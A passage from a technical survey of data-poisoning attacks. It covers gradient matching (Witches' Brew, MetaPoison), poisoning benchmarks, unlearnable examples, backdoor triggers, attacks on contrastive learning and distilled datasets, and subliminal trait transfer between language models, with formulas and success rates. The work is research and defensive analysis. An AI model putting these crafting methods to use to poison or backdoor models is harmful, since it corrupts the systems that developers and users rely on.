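The victims in these tests were easier to attack than most real ones. By default they trained without data augmentation or regularisation, and the ResNet20 reached only about 80% accuracy. In tests with 30 victims for each of ten birds, adding augmentation or greatly changing the learning rate or batch size lowered success somewhat. *Witches' Brew*, which shares several authors with *MetaPoison*, later compared attacks under more realistic training, where *MetaPoison* succeeded 42.5% of the time on a ResNet-18.

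### Matching the gradient of the wrong label

The gradient matching attack in *Witches' Brew* does not need to simulate training steps. It uses other images to imitate the effect that the target example, with the wrong label, would have on the parameters. A clean-label attack cannot insert that mislabeled example directly.

Let $a=\nabla_w A(w)$ be the gradient of the attacker's loss. Let $p$ be the sum of the training gradients from the poisoned images, each with its correct label. The attacker minimises

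$$B = 1-\frac{a\cdot p}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so $B$ is 0 for a perfect match. Both gradients come from the surrogate, unlike in the gradient alignment of Demontis and colleagues. The attacker keeps the surrogate's parameters fixed and adjusts only the pixels of the poisoned images, with a limit on how much each pixel can change.

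Training moves the parameters a small distance $\eta$ against the gradient. For a step on the poison alone,

$$A(w-\eta p)\approx A(w)-\eta\,a\cdot p$$

If the cosine is positive, so is $a\cdot p$, and a small enough step lowers the attacker's loss, even though the developer's program trains the network only to reduce its loss on correctly labelled images.

If $a=(1,0)$ and $p=(0.6,0.8)$, their cosine is 0.6. A step of size 0.1 along $p$ then lowers the attacker's loss by about 0.06, compared with 0.1 if $p$ matched $a$ exactly. The second component of $p$, 0.8, moves the model in a direction that doesn't help the attacker.

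The clean images also contribute to the update, and they can outweigh a poison whose gradient only partly matches the one the attacker wants. Suppose the clean images' gradient is $(-0.5,0)$, which moves the network back towards the right answer. The total gradient is then $(0.1,0.8)$, and the attacker's loss still falls, but by only 0.01. If the cosine had been 0.4 instead, the poison's gradient would have been about $(0.4,0.92)$ and the total $(-0.1,0.92)$. The attacker's loss would then rise, even though the poison alone would have lowered it.

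*Witches' Brew* includes a proof that covers larger steps. Let $g$ be the whole training gradient, clean and poisoned together, and let $K$ limit how quickly the gradient of the attacker's loss can change. The loss is certain to fall if

$$\eta K < \cos(a,g)\,\frac{\lVert a\rVert}{\lVert g\rVert}$$

(The last fraction is upside down in the paper's statement of the result, but the proof has it as written here.) In the example, the clean images reduce the largest step that is certain to work from $0.6/K$ to about $0.15/K$. If the cosine also stays above some fixed positive number for the rest of training, the gradient of the attacker's loss shrinks to zero, so the loss stops falling, possibly before the target example changes label.

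The proof's strongest assumption is that the gradients stay aligned throughout the victim's training. The attacker has aligned them only for one set of parameters, which the victim may never pass through. The researchers therefore measured the alignment while ResNet-18 victims trained. It was positive early on in both the clean and poisoned networks, then turned negative in the clean network but stayed positive in the poisoned one. This is direct evidence that alignment can carry over from one random start to another, at least within one architecture.

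### Results with gradient matching

On CIFAR-10, the researchers randomly chose ten pairs of target image and poison class, crafted one set of poison for each pair, and trained eight new victim models with each set. When they poisoned 1% of the training data and changed pixel values by at most 16 out of 255, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time on ResNet-18, using a single surrogate model. Accuracy on other images stayed at about 92%.

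Without augmentation, the attack always succeeded. When the victim used random crops and flips that the attacker had ignored, success fell to 32.5%. When the attacker also applied random crops and flips while crafting the poison, it rose to 91.25%. The attacker needs to know only that the victim will use random crops, not which ones.

The attack is also fast enough to use on ImageNet. Crafting the poison took less than four hours on a graphics processor, starting from a public pretrained network, whereas the researchers estimated that *MetaPoison* would take more than 500 days. With a budget of 0.05% and pixel changes of up to 8, gradient matching fooled newly trained ResNet-18s in eight of ten cases, with one victim each.

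These budgets are large relative to a single class. ImageNet has 1,000 classes of similar size, so 0.1% of the data is about one class's worth of images. The attack takes all its poison from the class whose label the attacker wants. To get an otter classified as a Labrador with a 0.1% budget, the attacker must therefore alter nearly every Labrador image in the dataset, and even a 0.05% budget means altering about half of them. *MetaPoison* can instead spread its poison across classes, but when tested this way it altered 10% of CIFAR-10 and succeeded 40–50% of the time.

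However, the attack can work even if the victim trains on only part of the data. In *Witches' Brew*, the researchers randomly removed half of the ImageNet training data, clean and poisoned alike, and the attack succeeded in all five runs. With 70% removed, it succeeded in three of five.

### Other architectures

*MetaPoison* tested transfer between a six-layer convolutional network, VGG13 and ResNet20, with 1% of the training data poisoned. Poison crafted on ResNet20 succeeded more than 70% of the time on the other two. Poison crafted on VGG13 did much worse on ResNet20. The researchers suggest that this is because VGG13 lacks batch normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers inside a network during training. Batch normalisation, they suggest, may stop the poison from fitting the surrogate too closely. This explanation is little more than a guess, because the test covered only three networks,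 which differ in many other ways.

Gradient matching transferred less evenly. *Witches' Brew* reports 100 trials for each architecture, with a 1% budget and a tighter pixel limit of 8. Poison made with one ResNet-18 succeeded 45% of the time on other ResNet-18s, 36% on MobileNetV2 and 8% on VGG11. Using four ResNet-18 surrogates with different random starts raised success on ResNet-18 to 55% but not on VGG11, where it was 7%.

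Using a mixed group of six surrogates, two from each architecture, raised success on VGG11 to 35% and kept success on the other two architectures at 49% and 38%, so one poisoned dataset could work against all three. But the surrogates now included VGG11, so this result shows the benefit of guessing the victim's architecture correctly and doesn't test the attack on an architecture the attacker left out.

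### The tests on Google's AutoML

Both papers also attacked Google Cloud AutoML Vision, a service that trained image classifiers on customers' uploaded data without revealing the architecture or training settings.

*MetaPoison* used ResNet20 to poison dog images in CIFAR-10, uploaded the data to the service, and trained 20 models there, two for each of ten target birds. With a budget of 0.5%, the models classified the target bird as a dog more than 15% of the time, or in about four of the 20 models. For one bird, the paper also shows a model that the service trained on clean data for comparison.

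*Witches' Brew* tested its attack by uploading almost 950,000 ImageNet images to a model-training service, with the aim of making the trained model classify one photograph of an otter as a Labrador. The surrogate was a ResNet-18 and the budget was 0.1%, but the attack could change pixel values by up to 32, more than in the other ImageNet tests. The service's model was trained five times. It ranked "Labrador" first once and in the top five every time. The paper does not give the top five answers of a model trained on clean data, which might also have included "Labrador" because an otter looks somewhat like a dog. The one first-place ranking is therefore better evidence than the top-five rankings.

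The successes show that poison can work on a model whose architecture and training settings the attacker has never seen. Most attempts failed, though, so the tests don't show that an attacker can rely on it. The attacker also knew more than an outsider usually would, because the surrogates were trained on the same public datasets that the researchers then uploaded. The service didn't disclose its methods, so it may have fine-tuned a pretrained network instead of starting from random parameters. Both tests date from 2020 and are weak evidence about the services that developers use now.

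### How much the test set-up matters

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) made the strongest criticism of this literature in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, the conference version of the 2020 benchmark mentioned earlier. They reran four attacks under conditions close to those of the original papers, then changed one condition at a time. The attacks were feature collision, the convex polytope attack and two backdoors. The clean-label backdoor is tested on networks trained from scratch, and the hidden-trigger backdoor uses a form of feature collision. The table gives success rates in percent, mostly from 100 trials each.

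| Condition | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the original test | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 |
| Standard optimiser, normalised data and augmentation | 51 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| ResNet-18 as victim | 4 | 88 | 80 | 18 |
| Pixel changes of at most 8 | 7 | 80 | 10 | 59 |
| Victim pretrained on a different dataset | 16 | 100 | 2 | 25 |
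| Unknown architecture | 4 | 16 | 86 | 2 |
| Target image mirrored left to right | 7 | 40 | – | – |

(The convex polytope attack already used a ResNet-18, and the clean-label backdoor already used a victim of a different architecture, so those entries repeat the first row.)

Every attack lost most of its success under at least one ordinary change. Normalising and augmenting the data nearly eliminated the success of the clean-label backdoor, which had looked strong on networks trained from scratch. Some of the paper's numbers disagree. For the convex polytope attack with the standard optimiser, the text gives 19% and a table gives 12%. However, the drops in success are far larger than these discrepancies.

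Not all the failures in the unknown-architecture row are failures of transfer. The unknown victims for feature collision were ResNet-18s, and the attack also scored just 4% in the test with ResNet-18 as the victim, so it may not work on that architecture at all. The hidden-trigger backdoor fell from 18% in that test to 2% in the unknown-architecture row, which is better evidence that not knowing the victim matters.

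Schwarzschild and colleagues found that the percentage of training data poisoned is a poor measure of an attacker's budget. They kept it at 1% while increasing the training set from 500 images to 50,000. The success rate of the convex polytope attack fell from 100% to 26%, while that of the clean-label backdoor attack rose from 6% to 92%.

An attacker may not be able to control even 1% of the training data. The researchers searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each source. The largest source supplied between 5 and 14 of them, depending on the class. An attacker who controlled a tenth of the images of one class in a dataset with 1,000 classes would control 0.01% of the data.

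None of these one-at-a-time changes involved *MetaPoison* or gradient matching, so the table doesn't show how fragile those two attacks are. The augmentation results for gradient matching suggest that it has similar weaknesses when the attacker doesn't prepare for them.

### A common benchmark

The same paper tests every attack on a benchmark with the same target examples, pixel limit and training settings. On CIFAR-10, the attacker has one ResNet-18 and may change 1% of the training images, each pixel by at most 8. In the fine-tuning test, the victim uses either the attacker's own feature extractor or one of two architectures unknown to the attacker. In the other test, the victim trains from scratch, so the attacker may know its architecture but never its parameters. Success rates are again in percent.

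| Attack | Fine-tuning, known extractor | Fine-tuning, unknown architectures | From scratch, ResNet-18 | From scratch, MobileNetV2 | From scratch, VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Convex polytope | 33 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5 | 6.5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10 | 9.5 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
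| Gradient matching | – | – | 45 | 25 | 8 |

Gradient matching is the only attack in the benchmark that clearly works on networks trained from scratch. The other attacks' success rates of 0–4% could be ordinary errors by the victim networks. Gradient matching's 25% on MobileNetV2 is lower than the 36% reported in *Witches' Brew*, but with 100 trials in each test, chance could explain the difference. The benchmark doesn't include *MetaPoison*. It is not fully independent, because Tom Goldstein co-wrote *MetaPoison*, *Witches' Brew* and the benchmark.

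The ranking changes on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained VGG16 from scratch with 250 poisoned images, and the attacker knew the architecture. Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 11 of 25 trials (44%) and gradient matching in 8 of 25 (32%), which is too few trials to tell which attack is better. But the successes show that Bullseye Polytope, an attack based on features, can sometimes work on a network trained from scratch, even though it had almost no effect on CIFAR-10.

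### Turning malicious gradients into poison

*MetaPoison* adapted its method for an availability attack, but this raised the error by only a few percentage points. Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, raised it much more by giving the attacker far more access.

Their method starts from attacks on distributed training, where several computers each calculate a gradient and an attacker who controls one of them can send any numbers in place of its gradient. The attacker first chooses a harmful gradient, such as one that cancels or reverses normal training, then searches for images and labels whose own gradient is as close to it as possible. An exact match may not exist, because a small colour image has only 3,072 numbers to adjust and a network usually has many more parameters.

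The most effective version reduced a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 to guessing in three of four runs, with poison making up 1% of each batch. Bouaziz and colleagues call this the first such attack on neural networks by data poisoning alone. The same network did not collapse when the developer used Adam, a common optimiser that rescales the gradients, and the poison mainly slowed training. In one version of the attack with 20% poison, the network took 34 passes through the data instead of 4 to reach its best accuracy, which fell from 67% to 61%.

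Bouaziz and colleagues did not test whether poison crafted on one network would damage another. Their attacker reads the victim's current parameters at every training step and adds new poison each time, while the other attackers in this section craft their poison once and never see the victim. The researchers call their assumptions impractical for now and suggest surrogate models as future work. Their result shows how much damage poisoned data can do in the worst case.

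### A distilled dataset from the attacker

*Osmosis Distillation* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, March 2026) reports much higher success across architectures. The attacker publishes a distilled dataset, a small set of synthetic images meant to replace a much larger one in training. The images look like CIFAR-10 pictures, but their features resemble those of handwritten digits. A model trained on them learns to recognise CIFAR-10 objects and, without its developer's knowledge, handwritten digits. The attacker can then use the developer's model for this hidden task.

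This attack also imitates training, but over a longer stretch. Before distillation, the attacker has a larger set of disguised images. They train a surrogate on it and record the parameters along the way. They then adjust the distilled images to make the following ratio small:

$$\frac{\lVert \hat w_{t+i}-w^*_{t+g}\rVert^2}{\lVert w^*_t-w^*_{t+g}\rVert^2}$$

Here $w^*_t$ and $w^*_{t+g}$ are the surrogate's parameters at an earlier and a later point in its training on the larger set, and $\hat w_{t+i}$ are its parameters after some steps on the distilled images. The ratio is 0 if training on the distilled images leads to the same parameters as training on the larger set, and 1 if it leaves the surrogate as far from the later point as it was at the start.

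With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, the reported success rates were 98.8% on ResNet-18, 97.9% on DenseNet-121, 97.1% on ConvNeXt-T and 95.5% on MobileNetV3. The rate was at most about three points lower on the other three architectures than on the surrogate's own. The paper gives one number for each victim model, without a margin of error.

These rates aren't comparable with the 45% or 8% for gradient matching. Shi and colleagues define success as accuracy on the hidden digit task, where guessing scores about 10%. Their victims fine-tune pretrained networks, which already have useful features. Most importantly, their attacker supplies the whole fine-tuning dataset, 50 images per class, while the attacker in the benchmark controls only 1% of the images and has to overcome the effect of the other 99%.

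The victim model's low accuracy might give the attack away. It reached only 64–68% on CIFAR-10, but Shi and colleagues found that models trained on a clean distilled dataset of the same size did about as well, so a developer who compared the two datasets would notice little difference. Mixing in real images could weaken the attack. Its success rate fell only slightly when real images made up as much as half of the mixture, but dropped sharply when they made up more than 70%.

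## Poison that works through patterns most models learn

Feature-based attacks and gradient matching depend on details of the surrogate that the victim may not share. Some other poison transfers because the attacker adds an easy-to-learn pattern that predicts the label, and most models learn that pattern instead of the content of the images. The victim's decision boundary doesn't have to resemble the surrogate's, and sometimes the attacker doesn't need a surrogate.

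### A small data set with a giveaway

Suppose a classifier tells cats from dogs by their ears, snout and tail. Each feature is 1 if it looks like a cat's and −1 if it looks like a dog's, and an animal is a cat if at least two of its features are cat-like. The training set has one photograph for each of the eight combinations, so it has four cats and four dogs. The attacker adds a faint pattern to every photograph. This pattern acts as a fourth feature, which is 3 for cats and −3 for dogs. New photographs don't have the pattern, so their fourth feature is 0.

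The training algorithm for a decision tree picks the yes-or-no question that best separates the classes, and adds another only if a group still contains both classes. On clean data, the tree needs up to three questions and classifies all eight photographs correctly. On the poisoned data, it needs only one, "is the pattern above 0?" The answer is no for every new photograph, so the tree classifies every animal as a dog.

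A perceptron is a linear classifier that multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and answers "cat" if the total is positive. The weights start at 0. After each mistake in training, it adds the photograph's features to the weights if the animal is a cat and subtracts them if it is a dog. (A total of 0 counts as a mistake.)

Suppose the first photograph is a cat with features (1, 1, −1). On clean data, the perceptron corrects its weights on this photograph and then twice more, reaching (1, 1, 1), which classifies every photograph correctly. On the poisoned data, the first correction gives (1, 1, −1, 3). The pattern now adds 9 to every cat's total and −9 to every dog's, while the other features add at most 3 either way. The perceptron makes no more mistakes in training, so its weights stop changing. On new photographs without the pattern, a cat-like tail counts towards "dog",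 and the perceptron misclassifies four of the eight possible combinations of features.

Both learners are now no better than guessing, but they make different mistakes. The tree is wrong about every cat, and the perceptron is wrong whenever the ears and snout don't match. The two learners give the same label to only four of the eight new photographs, so the poison has harmed both without making their decision functions alike.

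The attack doesn't work on every learner. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training photograph, would still classify all eight correctly, because a new photograph's pattern value of 0 is equally far from 3 and −3. A weaker pattern of 1 and −1 would still work on the tree but not on the perceptron, which would keep making mistakes during training until it learned the right weights. Even the stronger pattern would fail on the perceptron if the first photograph it trained on happened to have three matching features.

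### Unlearnable examples

*Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) proposed using such patterns to protect personal photographs. The owner adds faint noise to the images before posting them, so that a company can't train a useful model on them. This is an availability attack in which the "attacker" is the owner of the data.

An availability attacker usually tries to raise the victim's loss. Huang and colleagues instead choose noise that lowers the training loss:

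$$\min_{w}\;\sum_i\;\min_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\ell\big(f_w(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the noise added to image $x_i$ with label $y_i$, and $f_w$ is the surrogate. No pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$, which is 8 on a scale of 255. The attacker trains the surrogate for a few steps, adjusts the noise to lower the surrogate's loss further, and repeats this cycle until the surrogate makes almost no errors on the noisy images. A model that can predict the label from the noise has little error left to reduce, so it learns little about what the objects look like.

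The noise can be different for each image or the same for every image in a class. In both cases the surrogate was a ResNet-18, and the researchers altered the whole training set. The table gives the victims' percentage accuracy on clean test images. Random guessing would be 10% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 1% accurate on the ImageNet subset, which has 100 classes.

| Victim | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, noise per image | CIFAR-10, noise per class | ImageNet subset, clean | ImageNet subset, noise per class |
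|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 91 | 29 | 17 | 71 | 2 |
| ResNet-18 | 95 | 20 | 16 | 77 | 3 |
| ResNet-50 | 94 | 19 | 13 | 80 | 3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 95 | 20 | 15 | 81 | 3 |

The noise worked about as well on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 as on the surrogate's architecture. It also transferred between data sets. When the researchers added noise crafted for ImageNet classes to the most similar CIFAR-10 classes, the accuracy of three different networks fell to around 10%.

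One comparison already suggested that the surrogate might not matter much. Random noise also stopped a network from learning when every image in a class had the same noise pattern. This happened only after about 15 passes through the data, so a developer could avoid most of the damage by ending training early.

### Why the noise is easy to learn

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, looked for what different kinds of availability noise had in common. They gave the noise from each image that image's label, then trained a linear classifier to predict the label from the noise alone. The classifier learned the right label for 91.5% of the samples of one kind of noise and 100% of the other four, compared with 49.9% of clean CIFAR-10 images, which means the noise was almost linearly separable.

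Faint noise can be a strong signal to a linear classifier because an image contains so many numbers. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, and changing each by 8/255 can shift the classifier's weighted total as much as changing about 96 of them from their minimum to their maximum value.

This doesn't prove that separability causes the damage, since the noise might have other properties in common. Yu and colleagues therefore made separable noise without a surrogate or any images. They gave each class a corner of a high-dimensional cube and drew random points around it. They turned each coordinate into an 8-by-8 block of pixels, scaled the result down until it was faint, and added it to the images of that class.

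On CIFAR-10, this synthetic noise reduced accuracy to 13.5% for ResNet-18, 14.9% for ResNet-50, 10.6% for DenseNet-121 and 28.3% for VGG-11. It took less than three seconds to make, compared with about an hour for the noise of Huang and colleagues. Without the blocks, networks trained with random crops and flips kept a high accuracy, so the pattern also has to work after the victim's data augmentation.

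The synthetic noise is strong evidence that similar decision boundaries don't explain the transfer here, because it was made without a surrogate model that the victims could resemble. The victims only needed to share a tendency to learn the easy pattern first.

Linear separability is sufficient in these tests, but it isn't necessary. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023) gives the counterexample of autoregressive noise, in which each pixel follows from its neighbours by a fixed rule. A linear classifier fitted only 39.6% of this noise, compared with 53.9% of clean images in the same test. Yet the noise is about as effective as the others against convolutional networks. These networks are good at detecting local rules of this kind, so how easy a pattern is to learn depends on the model.

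They also found that networks trained on unlearnable data often learn more than their accuracy suggests. They froze the features of such networks and trained a new last layer on 5,000 clean images. With one kind of noise, this raised accuracy to 70%, compared with 36% for a network with random features. With the per-image noise of Huang and colleagues, accuracy reached only 40%.

Separability also makes the poison easier to detect. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) proposes training a simple network on the suspect data. A linear network can fit only 46.5% of clean CIFAR-10, so a much better fit suggests poison. This test might miss autoregressive noise.

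### Contrastive learning

The victim models so far used supervised learning, where the network learns to predict labels. In contrastive learning, the developer makes two altered versions of each image, for example by cropping it differently, and trains the network to give both versions similar features. Many contrastive methods also push the features of different images apart. The developer then trains a final layer to predict the labels.

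In *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks*, Liu, Backes and Zhang (2023) tested whether poison made for one kind of training works on another. In their main CIFAR-10 test, they altered every training image and trained ResNet-18 networks on the result. SimCLR, BYOL, MoCo and SimSiam are contrastive methods that learn features without labels. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Poison made for | Supervised | SimCLR | BYOL | MoCo | SimSiam |
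|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *No poison* | 94.6 | 91.2 | 92.0 | 91.4 | 90.6 |
| Supervised, error-minimising noise | 18.5 | 88.8 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 88.9 |
| Supervised, adversarial noise | 6.9 | 75.3 | 76.7 | 76.0 | 75.2 |
| SimCLR | 93.8 | 38.7 | 87.3 | 78.7 | 39.1 |
| BYOL | 93.7 | 47.2 | 53.8 | 38.4 | 33.0 |
| MoCo | 93.5 | 44.9 | 72.8 | 44.8 | 50.2 |
| Both kinds of training | 37.3 | 35.4 | 38.6 | 31.0 | 15.6 |

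The error-minimising noise of Huang and colleagues lowered the accuracy of a supervised network by 76 percentage points but that of a SimCLR network by only 2. Poison made for SimCLR lowered SimCLR's accuracy by 52 points and a supervised network's by less than 1. Noise that transfers from ResNet-18 to DenseNet-121 can thus fail on another ResNet-18 trained by a different method. Poison made for SimCLR had little effect even on BYOL, which is also a contrastive method.

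Liu, Backes and Zhang attribute the failure to different mechanisms. Poison for supervised learning gives the network a linearly separable shortcut to the label. Poison for contrastive learning makes the two versions of an image easy to match, and it is much less linearly separable.

Results for another attack support this explanation. *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* (2022) adds linear separability to contrastive noise. In tests by Liu, Backes and Zhang, this version reduced supervised accuracy to 29.4% and SimCLR accuracy to 47.5%, although BYOL still reached 88.3%.

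Supervised contrastive learning uses labels to decide which images should have similar features, but it still reached 89.0% accuracy on the error-minimising noise, so the lack of labels can't be the whole reason for the failure. Data augmentation may be part of the explanation, because contrastive methods usually alter images more heavily. Adversarial noise crafted with stronger augmentation reduced SimCLR's accuracy to 42.9%, compared with 75.3% for the ordinary version of the noise.

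These results seem to contradict *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning* (He, Zha and Katabi, 2022), which reports that its contrastive poison also harms supervised models. The findings probably differ because Liu, Backes and Zhang tested only noise made separately for each image, whereas He and colleagues also considered noise shared by a whole class. Shared noise predicts the label directly, so it would give supervised learning a shortcut too.

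The last row of the table shows Liu, Backes and Zhang's attack, which alternates between the two kinds of training while crafting the noise. It works on both, but damages supervised learning less than noise made only to attack supervised learning. Across four other architectures, the best of the tested training methods reached about 42–45% accuracy on this poison.

A developer can also resist the noise without giving up supervised learning. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) reports that adversarial training, which trains the model on deliberately altered inputs, breaks the protection of error-minimising noise. Huang and colleagues had already found that a model trained this way on data containing their noise still reached 79% accuracy, even when they made the noise slightly stronger.

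### Networks that already know what to look for

Most tests of unlearnable examples used networks trained from scratch, but developers often start from a pretrained network. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, May 2026) compared the two. Seven existing kinds of noise limited a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 to 12–18% accuracy. When the network was pretrained on ImageNet and its early layers stayed frozen, accuracy was 47–67%. With error-minimising noise, accuracy rose from 18% to 65%. Clean images gave over 90% in similar tests, so the noise still did considerable damage.

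Accuracy depended heavily on which layers the developer froze. With autoregressive noise, it was 79% when the developer froze the first two of the network's four blocks and 12% when the developer froze the last two.

Wang and colleagues call their explanation semantic filtering. Pretrained early layers respond mostly to the broad shapes in natural images, while the noise consists largely of finer detail. The frozen early layers produced nearly identical features for clean and noisy images (cosine similarity above 0.98), so little of the noise reached the later layers. To test this explanation, the researchers pretrained a network on CIFAR-100 in a way that made its early layers focus more on image content. Accuracy on error-minimising noise rose from 58% to 72%, as their explanation predicts.

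Crafting the noise on a pretrained surrogate made the poison more effective only when the victim started from the same parameters. The victim's accuracy was 28% in that case and at least 45% when it started from other pretrained parameters, so this kind of poison does depend on the victim resembling the surrogate.

In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) show that pretraining can weaken the noise's effect even when no layers are frozen. They fine-tuned every layer of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, it reached 62% accuracy when trained on images with error-minimising noise and 84% when trained on clean images. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 55.5% and 55.7%, so the noise had almost no effect. As they replaced more pretrained layers with random ones, the noise gradually regained its effect. A network that can already recognise objects seems to rely less on the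 shortcut.

Stronger noise can overcome some of this advantage. Li and colleagues crafted noise that makes a pretrained surrogate give an image the wrong label, whatever the image shows. This noise reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 14–22% across four pretrained architectures. Wang and colleagues designed noise to get through the early layers and reported accuracy of 28–42%. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Wang and colleagues froze the early layers and Li and colleagues did not.

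### Backdoor triggers without a surrogate

Simple backdoors also use a pattern that is easy to learn, called a trigger, but the attacker adds it again to inputs when the model is in use. In *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the attacker trained a street-sign classifier with such a trigger and gave the classifier to the victim. The backdoor could survive when someone later retrained the network for another task, and accuracy then fell by 25% on average when the trigger was present.

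The attacker doesn't need to train the network, though. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) studies an attacker who only adds a few examples to the training data, without knowing the victim's architecture, parameters or other training data.

In the cat-and-dog data, such an attacker could copy a photograph of a dog, add the pattern and label the copy "cat". The original and the copy differ only in the pattern, so any model that fits both labels must use the pattern, whatever kind of boundary it draws. The model might respond to the pattern only in very similar photographs, which is one reason to poison several different ones.

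The same trigger can work on models with different decision boundaries, because they all trained on data that linked it to the same label. The tree and the perceptron above both classify every animal as a cat when someone adds the cat pattern to new photographs, but without the pattern they give the same label to only half of the photographs. A trigger is therefore about as likely to work on models with dissimilar boundaries as on models with similar ones, so its success is weak evidence that their boundaries are similar.

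Some patterns work better than others. When Schwarzschild and colleagues swapped the trigger patches of two backdoor attacks, the clean-label backdoor's success rate fell 84 percentage points to 2%, while the hidden-trigger backdoor's fell only 8 points to 51%. An attacker without a surrogate still has to choose a pattern that the victim model will learn.

### How much of the data the attacker must alter

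Unlearnable examples may work on so many architectures simply because they change so much of the data, which makes them hard to compare with attacks that alter only 1% of it. Results from Huang and colleagues support this explanation. They altered different shares of CIFAR-10 and trained a ResNet-18 either on all the images or on only the clean ones. The table gives test accuracy in percent for noise made separately for each image.

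| Share of images altered | Trained on clean images only | Trained on all images |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93.8 | 94.4 |
| 40% | 92.6 | 93.1 |
| 60% | 89.8 | 91.9 |
| 80% | 84.3 | 86.9 |
| 100% | – | 19.9 |

Even with 80% of the images altered, accuracy was 86.9%, slightly better than if the developer had thrown the altered images away. The altered images contributed little to the model, which is a fairly good result for someone protecting their own photographs but a failure for an attacker who wants to damage the model.

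The toy data set shows why clean images help so much. If the developer adds the eight original photographs without the pattern, the tree can no longer sort every photograph with one test and has to use ears, snout and tail. The perceptron makes two more mistakes, and correcting them brings its first three weights to (1, 1, 1). Both models then classify new photographs correctly.

*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) also found that earlier kinds of noise occasionally raise accuracy when mixed with clean data. It reports that its own method lowers accuracy at every proportion tested.

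However, poisoning a small share of the data can be enough if it includes every image of one class. In a face recognition test, Huang and colleagues altered all the photographs of 50 of the 10,575 people in a data set. The trained network recognised those 50 people 16% of the time and everyone else 86% of the time. It had no clean photographs of the 50 to correct the shortcut. Yu and colleagues got a similar result, 13.6%, with their synthetic noise.

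A backdoor attacker can leave most of the data alone, because clean images don't contain the trigger and training on them doesn't push the network to unlearn it. *BackdoorBench* (2024), which tests 12 backdoor attacks on four architectures, including a transformer, poisons only 0.1% to 10% of the data.

A targeted attacker can't add a trigger to the target example, and clean images of its true class usually remain in the training data. If they can poison only 1% of the data, they have to rely on methods such as gradient matching, whose success still depends on how closely the victim model resembles the surrogate.

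## Language models: shared origins and transfer across families

Attackers can't adjust a word by a tiny amount the way they can adjust a pixel's brightness, so attacks on language models mostly use whole sentences or documents. Many developers fine-tune the same base model, a network already trained on a large body of text, so the surrogate and the victim may start from identical parameters.

### Subliminal learning

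*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) found that one model can pass a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait, if both models share a base model. The model that writes the data is the teacher, and the model that trains on it is the student. In a deliberate attack, the teacher is the surrogate and the student is the victim. Traits can also transfer by accident during distillation, the common practice of training one model on another's output.

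*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) summarises the design. The researchers give the teacher a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats. They collect its answers to unrelated requests, such as continuing a list of numbers, and fine-tune the student on those requests and answers. They then ask the student questions related to the trait. A typical later replication, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), removes any answer that mentions the trait, trains each student on 10,000 of the remaining answers, and tests it with 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

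Students acquired the trait most reliably when they came from the same base model as the teacher. When a Qwen model trained on data from GPT-4o, the effect was close to zero, according to Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) in *Phantom Transfer*. In a later experiment in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen2.5-7B teacher instructed to love cats wrote one million number sequences, and two students trained on them. The Qwen2.5-7B student named cats in 57–80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. The Llama-3.1-8B student did so in a few percent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training. Each setting had only one run, but smaller experiments with two runs per student showed the same gap.

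A result near zero can occur even when two models are similar enough for transfer. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the effect in Qwen students weakened or disappeared when the system prompt differed between training and testing. Students can also develop a different trait from the one being tested. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found that some students came to prefer something similar to the teacher's favourite instead of the favourite itself.

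### Why a shared start helps

Cloud and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, a student with the same starting parameters as its teacher moves in the teacher's direction. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) gives a linearised version of the argument in a few lines.

Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting parameters. The teacher acquires the trait by a small step $d$, which takes it to $\theta_0 + d$. Let $f(\theta)$ be the list of outputs that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives on the unrelated inputs. The Jacobian $J$ is a table of how fast each of these outputs changes as each parameter changes. For a small step,

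$$f(\theta_0+d)-f(\theta_0)\approx J d$$

The student starts at $\theta_0$ and trains to reduce half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. With step size $\eta$, its first training step is

$$s = \eta\, J^{\top} J d$$

The inner product of this step with the teacher's is

$$d\cdot s = \eta\,(Jd)\cdot(Jd) = \eta\,\lVert Jd\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

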